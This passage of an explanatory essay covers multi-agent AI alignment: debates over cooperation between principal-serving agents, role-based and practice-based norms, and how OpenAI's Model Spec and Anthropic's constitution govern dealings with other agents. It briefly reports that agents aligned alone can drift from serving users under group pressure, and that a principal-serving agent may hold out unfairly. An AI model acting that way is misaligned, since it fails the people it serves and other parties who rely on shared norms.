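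The delegation-games theorem doesn't settle this debate, because it takes the agents' ability to co-operate as given, whereas Christiano and Kosoy expected capable agents to acquire it. The experiments on normative disagreement support Critch more directly, since those agents were trying to be fair and still failed. But they were simple agents that couldn't talk to one another, and more capable ones might have agreed on a standard of fairness before they started. Much therefore depends on whether agents can negotiate before competition forces them to act. Even if they can, an agent can benefit from insisting on its own terms when the other side is flexible, so one that faithfully serves its principal may hold out for too much.

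### Norms from roles and from practice

Other researchers think that serving a principal's preferences is the wrong starting point. Writing with colleagues in 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan, who also co-wrote the study of agents learning norms in an orchard, argued that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The group argued that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on those standards.

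People can agree on such a standard without agreeing on weights. The hospital and the courier firm may never settle whose deliveries matter more, but both may accept "whoever reaches the corridor first goes first" because it is better than a collision. The rule gives each robot a conditional target without anyone having to write down a W.

In 2025, Joel Leibo and colleagues went further by questioning the assumption that reasonable people would eventually agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough under ideal conditions. They treated disagreement as permanent and proposed that AI systems should follow what is appropriate in each setting, that communities should be able to adapt those norms, and that authority over the norms should be spread across many institutions. This fits Trivedi and colleagues' view that societies, rather than single systems, select good equilibria.

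Also in 2025, Florian Carichon and colleagues argued that interactions between agents can cause misalignment. An agent that serves its user well when it works alone may stop doing so under pressure from a group. If so, developers can't align each agent first and deal with co-operation later.

Someone who shares Christiano's view can reply that people care about roles and norms, so an agent properly aligned with its principal will care about them too. Stakeholders would also need representatives to negotiate the standards, and aligned agents could do that job very well. Defenders of the role-based view can answer that an agent that follows a norm only because its principal values it will break the norm once the principal stops valuing it. The other robots in the corridor need to rely on the rule whoever the principal is.

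The role-based view has its own difficulties. Negotiated standards depend on who takes part and how much power they have, which brings back the problem of weights in another form. Norms that grow from practice can be useless or harmful, as the orchard experiment showed. Judging one community's norms to be worse than another's requires some standard for comparing them, even if no agent is told to maximise it.

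### What AI developers ask of their agents

AI companies already publish rules for how their models should behave around other agents, and these rules don't give the models a global objective. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that models should keep the company's aim of benefiting humanity in mind when they interpret the rules, but should not act directly to benefit humanity unless someone tells them to. It also gives no authority by default to text that reaches a model through a tool, which can include another agent's output.

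Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets several conditional targets. Claude should follow its principals' instructions within limits, but treat instructions from other agents as information. It should be courteous to other agents that are courteous, and may become suspicious of those that act with hostile intent. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. This is close to the arrangement Christiano had in mind, but adds some duties to outsiders.

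The constitution also contains a few fixed constraints, such as never helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. These limit what Claude does without giving it a goal to pursue, so Claude must not help with an attack but does not have to do whatever would best prevent one. Under the constitution, Claude should make most other decisions by weighing the benefits and harms to everyone involved. This weighing comes closest to a global objective, although it has no formula or fixed weights.

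Fixed constraints like these avoid two of the problems with conditional targets. An agent can always comply by refusing, so any number of agents can comply at once without having to predict each other. Two agents following the courtesy rule, however, can comply either by both being courteous or by both being suspicious. They would reach the better result by starting out courteous, as long as both companies made that the default.
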